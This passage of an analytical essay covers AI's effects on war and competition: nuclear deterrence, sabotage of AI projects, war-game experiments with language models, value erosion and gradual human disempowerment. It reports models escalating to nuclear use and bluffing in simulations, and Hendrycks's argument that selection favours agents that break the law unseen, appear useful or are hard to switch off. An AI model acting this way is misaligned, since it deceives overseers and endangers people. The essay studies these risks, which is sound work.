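The outbreak of the First World War seems to combine all these pressures. The continental powers planned to move millions of men by rail, on timetables prepared long in advance. A state that mobilised late risked facing an enemy already in position. Germany had the least time to spare, because it intended to defeat France before Russia's slower army was ready. Once Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, every day of diplomacy appeared to shorten Germany's head start.

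On 1 August the Kaiser briefly believed that France might stay out of the war, and asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise such a deployment. Germany invaded Belgium on its way to France, and Britain entered the war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor gave the best-known version of this account in *War by Timetable* (1969).

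Other evidence suggests the timetables were less decisive. Hermann von Staab, who had run the German general staff's railway division, later published a book arguing that he could have sent four of the seven armies east within about two weeks. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the statesmen of 1914 fully understood that mobilisation meant war, so they did not start it unknowingly.

Germany's leaders also had a motive to fight before Russia grew stronger. Russia was due to complete a major expansion of its army around 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the frontier faster. If that was the main reason for war, looser timetables might have given the diplomats a few more days without changing the outcome. The generals' belief in the offensive also proved wrong once trench warfare began, but it had already shaped their plans.

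### Could AI make nuclear forces vulnerable?

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack. In the game, a state has no reason to strike first if its rival's forces are sure to survive. If a state loses 10 by attacking a waiting rival, the same as it loses in a mutual attack or when its rival strikes first, then s is zero and the threshold rises to 1, so attacking is never better than waiting, however suspicious the state becomes.

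AI might weaken this protection in several ways. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that better analysis of intelligence could reveal where missiles and submarines are, and that autonomous weapons could disable command systems especially quickly. Submarines matter most because they are the hardest part of an arsenal to find. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) discuss the possibility of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide.

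In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI could make a state highly confident that a disarming strike against well-prepared nuclear forces would succeed. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of pieces of hardware and software would have to work the first time, and nobody could rehearse the operation realistically. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that combining the necessary sensor data may be computationally intractable even for quantum computers, especially if the defender uses decoys.

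An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of 12 submarines has only a 54% chance of destroying them all, if the chances are independent. If it also has to destroy 100 mobile launchers, with a 99% chance for each, the chance of destroying everything falls to about 20%, and any submarine or launcher that survives could destroy a city.

The independence assumption matters because one flaw in a shared command network could disable many weapons at once. Fearon thinks a cyberattack on communications would have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also keep critical systems off outside networks, and combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. If submarines did become easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior,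 Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, respectively.

If Fearon is right, AI also gives states less reason for preventive war. A nuclear-armed state can remain very hard to invade even if its rivals are far richer and better equipped. North Korea has 2% of China's population and 7% of the United States' population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against either. A lead in AI would then give a state economic power and battlefield advantages, but not the ability to conquer a nuclear rival.

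Fearon's argument is strongest for large and varied arsenals, and weaker for a state with a few missiles in known places. It also does not rule out danger after a new capability appears and before others have adapted to it. The adaptations may be dangerous too. Fearon mentions missiles that need no contact with their commanders after launch, which would be harder to jam but impossible to call back. He considers a premeditated first strike unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in an intense crisis.

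Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders could act on the fear that a rival was close to a disarming capability, even if that capability was a fantasy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that nuclear powers that felt less secure would have to take increasingly ambiguous warnings seriously. In the earlier false-alarm example, the state could safely wait out a 16% chance of attack only while it trusted its forces to survive.

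### Deterring AI projects with sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the fear behind preventive war. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project rather than risk being overwhelmed. They want to base a system of deterrence on this expectation, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that made a bid for dominance would know that its rivals could disable its AI, by methods ranging from covertly degrading a training run to physically attacking data centres.

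Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such threats could work because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and a few suppliers make the best hardware. They also describe how states could keep the threats from getting out of hand by explaining in advance how they would escalate, continuing to discuss red lines, and letting others verify what their data centres were doing. The main red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously and design their own successors.

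Critics reply that this red line would be hard to see. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that AI progress, unlike an unmistakable nuclear launch, comes in small steps, and a rival may be unable to judge how threatening any of them is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a similar objection. Human researchers could also hand their work to AI gradually, with no obvious day on which the research became autonomous.

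The target could use deterrence too. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. An earlier paper he wrote with two colleagues, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), also criticised the proposal. It warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

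Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many of these criticisms judge sabotage by the standards of nuclear retaliation. Sabotage aims to disable a project before it succeeds, so the saboteur doesn't need an arsenal that can survive an attack or a clear culprit to punish. They also note that vague threats can deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. A state that continued its project despite the threat of sabotage would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down.

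Hendrycks and Khoja also say that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would endanger peace with or without MAIM. This is true, but a government that has already planned and announced sabotage can act more quickly on a mistaken report. Whether the policy helps depends on whether the talks and inspections would accompany the threats. Rivals that trusted each other enough to open their data centres would have less need for sabotage, although Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of it to push rivals to negotiate.

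The two sides disagree most about speed. The critic David Abecassis argued that an intelligence recursion could take days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months or years. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so that no one gains complete dominance at any single moment. The threat would come too late if Abecassis is right, while Mazarr's scenario may leave little to prevent. MAIM makes most sense between those extremes, where a lead grows fast enough to frighten rivals but slowly enough for them to notice and act.

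### Language models in simulated crises

AI could also affect a crisis by advising the people who decide whether to fight. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which language models ran eight fictional countries. All five models tested showed some tendency to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks.

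In a later experiment, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), Jensen and colleagues gave seven newer models 400 expert-written scenarios and had them choose among set responses. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also tended to recommend less escalation when advising China and Russia than when advising the United States and Britain. A government that relied on such advice could end up with a more aggressive policy because of which model it used or which country the model was advising. However, the test included no opponent who could respond, so it measured the models' leanings rather than how a crisis would unfold.

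Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) pitted GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. The models could bluff by announcing one action and taking another, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

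At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in, even when it was losing badly. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply under a deadline, a pressure similar to the one that the timetables of 1914 supposedly created.

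These results show that models can reason their way into a nuclear exchange under one set of rules, but they are much weaker evidence about a real crisis. There were only twenty-one games, one researcher designed the scenarios and the list of options, and no people played the same games for comparison. A model may also treat a war game as fiction in which nobody dies. The more realistic danger is probably that a tired official will accept a model's confident recommendation because there are only minutes to decide, and none of these experiments tested that.

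### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A recent discovery shows how AI might give one side a temporary advantage. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

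Governments took the discovery seriously. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to move to the newer standards faster. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause, but it said the companies had restricted access to the findings.

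A state that could exploit such weaknesses might be able to read a rival's messages or impersonate its officials. The opportunity would last only until the rival replaced the vulnerable systems, so a state that intended to use it would have reason to hurry. States that don't know the secret can't tell how exposed they are, and they may suspect the worst of a government that knows more. A hidden, fast-moving advantage like this makes Fearon's bargaining problem harder.

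Several facts make this case less dangerous than the theory might suggest. Replacement standards already exist, and the companies' warning gives every country a reason to adopt them. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Bloomingbit (2026), the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others could soon do the same. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing such research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The printed random codes that Fearon recommends for nuclear forces, if used properly, don't depend on mathematical problems of this kind. No public evidence so far suggests that any government has considered using the weaknesses in an attack.

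### How AI might steady deterrence

AI can help the side that is hiding as well as the side that is searching. Fearon expects defenders to use it to create decoys and other deceptions. He also thinks that hacking may discourage attacks, because a commander who can't tell whether an enemy has tampered with his systems has one more reason not to start a complicated operation. Fearon calls this a mild force for peace if both sides are about equally vulnerable.

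Better warning systems should help too, but how much depends on how governments respond to them. If AI reduced false alarms in the earlier example from 5% of quiet nights to 0.5%, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 16% to 66%. A government with the threshold of 1/11 was already acting on every alarm, so it would launch a tenth as many mistaken attacks. A government with the threshold of 1/3 had ignored the alarms but would now act on them, so it would start to launch mistaken attacks. More accurate sensors are therefore safest for states whose forces can survive long enough to check whether an alarm is real.

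Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the collection that the most dangerous period is when states are unsure what their rivals' AI can do. She suggests that faster and more open development could shorten this period, and that advanced AI might later improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. Miles Brundage disagrees because he expects speed to make developers cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on states being open, which they may be least willing to do when they believe they are in a race.

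Rivals can cooperate to prevent surprise attacks without much trust in each other. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, Schelling argued that such cooperation is compatible with strong national defence and may even improve it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose AI-assisted inspections of data centres, which might let each side check what a rival's computers were doing. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while improving their intelligence gathering and keeping up in AI development. He accepts that promises alone would not be enough.

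Mazarr relies mainly on resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States take a similar approach and also develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it.

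Making data centres resilient conflicts with deterring rivals by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want data centres to remain vulnerable, because a state that can fully protect its project can ignore its rivals' objections. They also warn that heavy protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr wants data centres to be secure, because a state that expects its AI to survive has less reason to panic. The better policy depends on whether a state is more likely to start a war because it fears that a rival will attack or because it fears that nobody will be able to stop the rival from winning.

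## How could economic competition wear away human values?

The shipping firm is a small example of value erosion. It has to hand its decisions to AI because its competitors already have. The worry is that the same pressure could act on nearly everything people value, and that AI could make it much stronger.

### What has to be true

Value erosion requires three conditions. Keeping something that people value must make them less competitive, those who give it up must grow faster than those who keep it, and nothing must stop the faster growers from taking over. Any of these conditions may not hold. Treating staff well may not weaken a firm if it attracts better workers. A ruthless founder's advantage may vanish when generous heirs inherit the business. A law against child labour stops every firm from cutting costs that way.

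The conditions seem to have held for early farming. Allan Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the typical person's health and welfare probably fell between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Farming spread anyway, partly because it fed more people on the same land, and large groups could displace small ones. Dafoe argued that a technology only opens a door, and that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

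Many sociologists and historians of technology distrust such explanations. When they study how an invention developed, they find people with interests and ideologies making choices, and many dead ends, but no force that left anyone without a choice. Dafoe replies that close study of individual decisions is a poor way to explain trends that last for centuries. The two views can be reconciled. A group of foragers could choose not to farm, and many did, but over the centuries they lost land to groups that farmed.

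### Three different losses

Discussions of value erosion often fail to distinguish three things that people could lose. One is influence. Retired people might live comfortably on an economy that AI runs for them and still care about the same things as before, but have no say in anything beyond their own homes.

Human values can also disappear while people stay in charge. Every company might still have human directors, but they might all care only about growth because companies whose directors had other priorities have failed.

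People can also lose the chance to change course, which is called lock-in. A world government could preserve today's values by enforcing them forever, but it would stop later generations from correcting its mistakes.

Dafoe's 2020 essay on AI governance describes value erosion as the spread of countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values. This definition combines a loss of values with lock-in. Gradual disempowerment, a more recent idea, mainly concerns a loss of human influence. A loss of values or influence is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and very large, so someone who shows that people will have less say in the economy still has to show that they could not get it back.

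### How growth changes the timing

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. The first reinvests everything and grows by 5% a year. The second spends part of its returns on something it values, such as keeping people in charge of its firms, and grows by 4.5%. After a century the first group has about 132 times its starting wealth and the second about 82 times, so the second holds 82/(132 + 82), or 38%, of the total.

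If AI made both groups grow ten times faster, at 50% and 45%, the second group would still give up a tenth of its growth, but after a century it would hold only about 3% of the total. At the original rates, its share would take about 700 years to fall that far. People would therefore have decades rather than centuries to notice the problem and respond.

The second group is not poor in either case, but it loses anything that depends on its relative position, such as its ability to defend itself or to buy things in fixed supply. If the price of land rises in line with total wealth, a group that could once afford half the land can afford only 3% of it.

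The second group keeps falling behind because it spends a constant fraction of its wealth on what it values. If it instead spent a fixed sum each year, equal to a tenth of its first year's returns, that sum would become trivial as the group grew richer, and its share would never fall below 47% at either growth rate. Maintaining a cathedral costs roughly the same each year, but the cost of having a person check every business decision rises with the number of decisions. The argument for value erosion is therefore much stronger for human control of the economy than for many other things people value.

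### Hanson's workers and Bostrom's empty society

The economist Robin Hanson modelled part of this process in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). Machines can help human workers or replace them. While computers do only the jobs they are best at, they make the remaining human work more productive, and wages rise. Once computers can do most jobs, replacement can outweigh this effect, and wages may then fall as fast as the price of computers. If Hanson is right, good wages in the early years of automation are weak evidence about what will happen to wages later.

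In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagined an economy of "ems", software copies of human brains that run much faster than the originals. Ordinary people can't keep up, so they live off their investments. Employers copy whichever ems are most productive, and most of the population becomes short-lived copies of a few exceptional workers. Dafoe counts this as a scenario in which nearly everything of value that doesn't suit the market disappears, although Hanson puts little emphasis on this loss.

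Bostrom emphasised this risk in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He described one future in which uploaded minds do nothing but work, because play, humour and friendship no longer help anyone compete. In another, people replace more and more of their own mental functions with specialised software. The result is what he later called, in *Superintelligence*, "a Disneyland with no children", a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

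The second of these futures could happen only if the work doesn't require consciousness, and nobody knows whether it does. If only a conscious mind could do some valuable job, competition would preserve consciousness. The first future is less speculative, but Bostrom acknowledged a reason for hope there too. Art and humour may have evolved partly as demanding displays of a person's abilities, and such displays could stay useful. He did not think people should rely on this, since less demanding ways to demonstrate ability might replace them.

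Dafoe's version is the most general and does not depend on uploaded minds. When competition is intense and safety slows developers down, they sacrifice some safety. By the same reasoning, they will sacrifice anything else that slows them down. He suggested that global competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. The critic who had pointed out that parents pay extra for safe baby products replied that governments, which face little direct competition, had done much of the damage to privacy, and that consumers had given up the rest voluntarily for cheaper or better services. This objection is a good reason not to blame competition for every loss. But voluntary trades can still leave people with fewer options if a shop that respects privacy loses so many customers that it closes.

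### Natural selection among AI systems

In these accounts, competition acts on people, firms or copies of human minds. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it also acts on the AI systems themselves. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which don't require genes: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, developers base new models on old ones, and users copy the models that serve them best.

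Hendrycks then argues that the traits that spread will often be bad for people, and that they can spread even if no developer wants them to. Suppose some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell them only not to get caught. The second kind of agent has every option the first has and more, so on average it should make more money and win more customers. Agents that are hard to switch off, perhaps because a business constantly depends on them, are also more likely to survive.

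Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait, z, changes from one generation to the next:

Change in average z = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × Δz)/W

Here w is the number of copies an individual leaves, W is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its copies. The first term measures selection, and it is negative if individuals with more of the trait leave fewer copies. The second term measures everything that alters the copies themselves.

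Suppose half of all agents obey the law strictly and leave one copy each, while the other half obey it more loosely and leave 1.1 copies each. Selection alone reduces the strict share from 50% to 47.6% in one generation, and the share will keep falling towards zero if nothing else changes. But developers can offset this selection by editing the software. If they found and corrected about 4.5% of the loose copies in each generation, the strict share would stay at 50%. If they corrected 10%, it would rise towards 100%.

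People might not be able to keep up the repairs. Hendrycks points out that new generations of AI could eventually appear within minutes, and that AI systems might design their own successors. Developers would then need software to correct the copies automatically, and that software might itself need checking. They also have to notice the faults, because an agent that only appears useful spreads as well as one that is useful for as long as its owner can't tell them apart.

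Competition among AI systems may be less harmful than natural selection in the wild because people choose which systems to copy, much as breeders have produced dogs that are remarkably friendly to people. Hendrycks accepts that being useful to its owner helps an AI spread, and that beneficial traits can spread along with harmful ones. The comparison is reassuring about faults that annoy the buyer, but much less so about harm to other people, since a company may be very happy with an agent that quietly breaks the law at a stranger's expense.

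Hendrycks also defines "selfish" broadly, as behaviour that helps a system spread, often at others' expense, whatever its motives. He says an AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense, though it could do so while obeying every instruction. His argument gives good reason to expect many AI systems that are selfish in this mild sense, but much less reason to accept his conclusion that we should expect systems with no motivation to cooperate with people.

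### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence even if every AI does what it is told. Economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more, which is that all three have always needed people to function. If AI removes that need, people could lose power without anyone seizing it.

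In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. Firms make what people want because people can pay for it, mostly with money they earn doing work that firms need. If AI does that work instead, workers will receive much less income, and firms will have less reason to cater to them. People may also speed up the change by anticipating it, since a student who expects AI to do a job has little reason to train for it.

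Culture depends on people in a different way, because ideas and customs spread from person to person. Many harmful ones have spread widely, but an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. If AI systems increasingly write, select and pass on what people read and watch, an idea could spread without benefiting people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Conversations with it went viral and entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the behaviour had spread partly because machines reproduced it easily.

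States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats them too badly risks losing revenue or facing a revolt, and its police may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could supply the revenue, administration and force instead. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that relied on AI in this way to "rentier states", which live largely on income from oil or similar resources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. They also cite MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who argue that competition between states forces them to adopt effective methods of government, whether or not those methods are good for people.

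In this theory, disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Relative disempowerment might be quite pleasant. People would be richer than today and crime might be low, but their share of economic power would shrink, and elections would have little effect on what the state did. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which remain marginal within modern states even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to get food, energy or land because AI-run businesses could pay more for them.

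Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures influence each other in both directions. A healthy state could restrain a bad economy, or a healthy culture a bad state, but harm can also spread the other way. The tobacco industry, for example, used its wealth for decades to shape both laws and attitudes. Fixing one system can also move the problem to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it repairs the economic damage, but people who used to fund the state now depend on it.

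The weakest part of the theory is its assumption that institutions serve people mainly because the institutions depend on them. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet democratic governments work hard to please them. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Laws, habits and a sense of obligation can evidently keep institutions responsive to people long after that dependence has weakened. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that no country has yet tried to run without workers. That is true, but it also means that nobody has observed the situation they describe.

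The step from relative to absolute disempowerment also needs more support than the first step. Feeding everyone would take a tiny part of a vastly larger economy, so people would go hungry only if those in control cared almost nothing about them, or if people could no longer defend even a small share. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August 2026, points out that such accounts also assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment might instead cause a political revolt against AI, or leave companies with too few customers to fund the next generation.

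### Could people copy the winning strategy?

One reply to all these theories is that people with good values don't have to spend on them now. In the growth example, the second group could reinvest everything for a century and still have half of the total, so it would lose no influence by waiting until then to spend.

Paul Christiano gave the general form of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumes that if an AI with bad goals could gain flexible influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could gain about as much by doing the same thing. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for. Christiano builds on an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People can then divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the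 AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, people should end up with 99% of the influence.

The assumption is plausible for simple strategies such as investing. An AI that serves people can make the same investments as one that does not, with the profits going to people instead. Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to reason with, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might not know how to build capable AI that serves them. That is goal-specification failure, so the other ten are a better guide to whether value erosion could happen without it.

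Impatience is one of them. If the AI devotes all its resources to the future and people devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano considers this a one-time advantage, which a majority could reverse by, for instance, taxing savers. He is right if people set aside a fund for the future and never touch it. In the growth example, a group that put nine tenths of its wealth into such a fund and lived on the rest would still finish with about 47% of the total. But a group that spends a constant fraction of its wealth each year, as the second group did, keeps falling further behind.

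People also can't postpone acting on some of their values. A person who cares about running her own business or raising her children herself can't hand the task to an AI for a century and enjoy it afterwards. Christiano notes that people may also have scruples about how they acquire wealth, and that competitors without scruples could pull ahead unless the majority agreed to stop them.

People are also easier to attack than a machine with a simple goal. They need clean air and food, so anyone willing to threaten a plague can coerce them. If an AI's aim is to do what a certain person wants, a rival can defeat it by changing what that person wants. The person could guard against this by refusing to speak to anyone, but few people would accept living that way.

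Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with two of the failures on his list, also objected that people make mistakes about their own long-term interests. An AI that defers to those mistakes, he argued, will do worse than one that pursues a fixed goal as cleverly as it can, and a person may be unable to understand, let alone copy, a subtle strategy. Christiano answered that people could give their AI a broad instruction, such as to make money and keep them in control of it, which would let the AI use strategies its owner could not have invented. But the owner would then have to trust the AI's account of whether he was still in control.

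The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this problem in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, which assumed that researchers had already learned how to make AI do what people intend. His hardest case is a contest between good values and "locust-like" ones, which favour growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Carlsmith considers failures of strategy-stealing, where those with good values can't keep up by copying their rivals' strategies, a deeper threat than wasteful conflict, because good values could lose even without a war.

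Patience works best if the competition eventually ends. If rivals divide up all the available resources and each can easily defend its share, the patient group can safely start spending. But there may never be a good time to start if a faster-growing neighbour can always take the group's share.

### Would property protect people?

People might do well even if nobody wanted to hire them, as long as they owned the companies and machines that did the work. A retired shareholder can receive a firm's profits without understanding how it operates. On this view, the loss of jobs is a problem of distribution, and wealthy owners could keep both their comforts and the power to decide what the economy produces.

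This works for people who own enough and can rely on the law. Most people have little wealth apart from their ability to work, so they would depend on gifts or redistribution. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, doubts they would get either. He argues that the owners of capital have needed workers throughout history, and that this mutual dependence has helped sustain democratic institutions. Elites who could rely on AI and robots for production and defence would have no incentive to support a basic income, and might try to undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case. He also assumes that elites act almost entirely from self-interest, which is not true of some wealthy people.

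Even large owners could lose their position. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats stayed rich for a long time, so the example is better evidence that owners could lose influence than that they could become poor. It also suggests that owning older assets is not enough to keep power when the fastest growth is elsewhere. Modern investors, unlike the aristocrats, can buy shares in the whole stock market, but that doesn't include new companies that never sell shares to the public.

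Property is also only as secure as the institutions that enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who consider a future in which AI multiplies so quickly that competition for resources makes basic necessities unaffordable, and people are too weak to protect what they own. A state that no longer needed its citizens could tax their shares away. It would have some reason to respect property if AI-run companies relied on the same laws to enforce their contracts. But a legal system can protect companies' property well while neglecting individuals' property, and some already do.

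### Could law stop the selection?

Competition erodes values only if nothing stops the faster growers, and governments often stop them. An annual tax on the first group's wealth would remove its advantage at a rate of about 0.5% in the slower growth example and about 3.3% in the faster one. The government could spend the money on whatever the second group was trying to preserve.

Existing laws require employers to pay social security contributions for human staff and follow rules on minimum wages and safety, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. Kulveit and colleagues include this difference among the incentives to replace people with AI. A government could reduce this difference by shifting taxes from wages to AI-generated income, without having to predict how AI will develop.

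Laws that limit AI are harder to enforce when obeying them means giving up more economic value. If companies could double their profits by letting AI make their decisions, they might respond to a rule requiring human approval of each decision by having employees click "approve" all day. Countries that enforced the rule strictly would also grow more slowly than countries that did not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps unless governments coordinate internationally. Hendrycks also thinks global coordination could thwart natural selection among AIs, though he says it would take an unprecedented amount.

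Bostrom's answer in 2004 was a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own position and to the values it protects. It need not be a world government in the usual sense, and it could allow a lot of competition as long as it used taxes and rules to offset the advantage of those who sacrificed too much to compete. A singleton would solve the coordination problem completely, which would reduce the risk of people losing their values. But it would increase the risk of lock-in, because nobody could compete with it or escape it, and a mistake in its design or a tyrant in charge of it might last forever.

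Less drastic measures may be enough. Christiano observes that a large majority doesn't have to copy a dangerous minority's strategy, because it can forbid that strategy. In the growth example, the two groups start equal, and even in the faster version the careful group holds about 42% of the total after ten years. It could negotiate from a much stronger position then than a century later, when it holds 3%.

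### What if values change for the better?

Some of the values that past generations lost were worth losing. A slave owner in 1800 might have correctly described abolition as an erosion of his values. Competition has also helped produce things people admire, such as trust between traders and cooperation within groups. Anyone who assumes that any change from the values of 2026 would be a catastrophe is also assuming that moral progress has ended.

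Christiano takes this reply seriously. He imagines a sixteenth-century noble who wants to influence the future. If the noble has very specific wishes, he will probably be disappointed, but if he thinks later generations will be wiser and should get what they want, he only needs to help civilisation avoid rash actions. Christiano's own values come from many generations that each gave way to the next, so he is inclined to give way too. As a first guess, he worries about this kind of drift perhaps a tenth as much as about other kinds.

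Hanson trusts this process less. In *The Past and Future of Good and Evil* he argues that the strongest selection has usually taken place in harsh, norm-breaking parts of life. Predators evolved bigger brains than their prey, and human foragers became clever largely by pretending to serve the group while plotting with their allies. If he is right, the process that made people intelligent rewarded them for seeming good at least as much as for being good. Competition may still have produced real kindness, but nobody designed it to, and in different circumstances it could make people less kind.

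Kulveit and colleagues describe a limit on very harmful ideas, which tended to ruin the communities that held them. AI could make that limit much weaker by keeping such ideas in circulation. Ideas that are easy to promote would also have a greater advantage. Christiano suggests that it might be easier to persuade people to adopt a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to pursue subtler values. He is willing to defer to descendants who change their minds after a good argument, but he would not conclude that people's conversion to that ideology was probably fine if someone had used a computer to search through every possible argument for one that converted them.

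## Is there evidence that human values or influence are already eroding?

Several trends are moving in the direction that the theory of value erosion predicts, but nobody has yet tied any of them firmly to AI. To show a link, researchers would need to measure a loss of influence or of something else that people value, show that competition caused it, and show that AI created or increased the competitive pressure. For the shipping firm, they would have to find that companies run by people were losing business to cheaper rivals, and that the rivals were cheaper because AI made their decisions.

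Weak evidence today would not refute the theory. In Hanson's model, wages rise in the early years of automation and fall only later. A slow loss can also be hard to detect in noisy figures. In the faster of the two growth examples, the careful group's share falls by about 0.8 percentage points a year over the first decade. One official measure of American workers' share of output fell by that much in a single quarter of 2026.

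### Workers' share of income

If firms are coming to need people's work less, as Kulveit and colleagues predict, workers should receive a smaller share of national income. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report on official data, puts wages and benefits at 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. It reports that workers' share for the full year is likely to be under half for the first time since 1929. A different measure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, fell from 53.7% in the first quarter to 52.9% in the second. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) reports that this was the lowest figure since the series began in 1947.

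The decline in workers' share is real, but it began long before modern AI. Common Dreams puts the share at about 58% in 1970 and says that its fall accelerated in the 2000s, as unions shrank, companies merged and production moved abroad. Some of these pressures were competitive, since a manufacturer whose rivals had moved to a cheaper country had a strong reason to follow. The figures therefore offer some support for the idea that competition can deprive people of things they value, but little evidence about AI's role. Daily Sabah lists AI only as a potential recent cause.

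AI could also lower workers' share of income without replacing anyone. Suppose workers receive 52 out of a total income of 100. If a boom in data centres adds 5 in profits for chip makers and cloud companies, and nothing else changes, the workers' share falls to 49.5%, even though nobody has lost a job or any pay. An investment boom of roughly this kind is under way, and it may explain some of the recent fall. If so, part of the fall could reverse when the boom ends.

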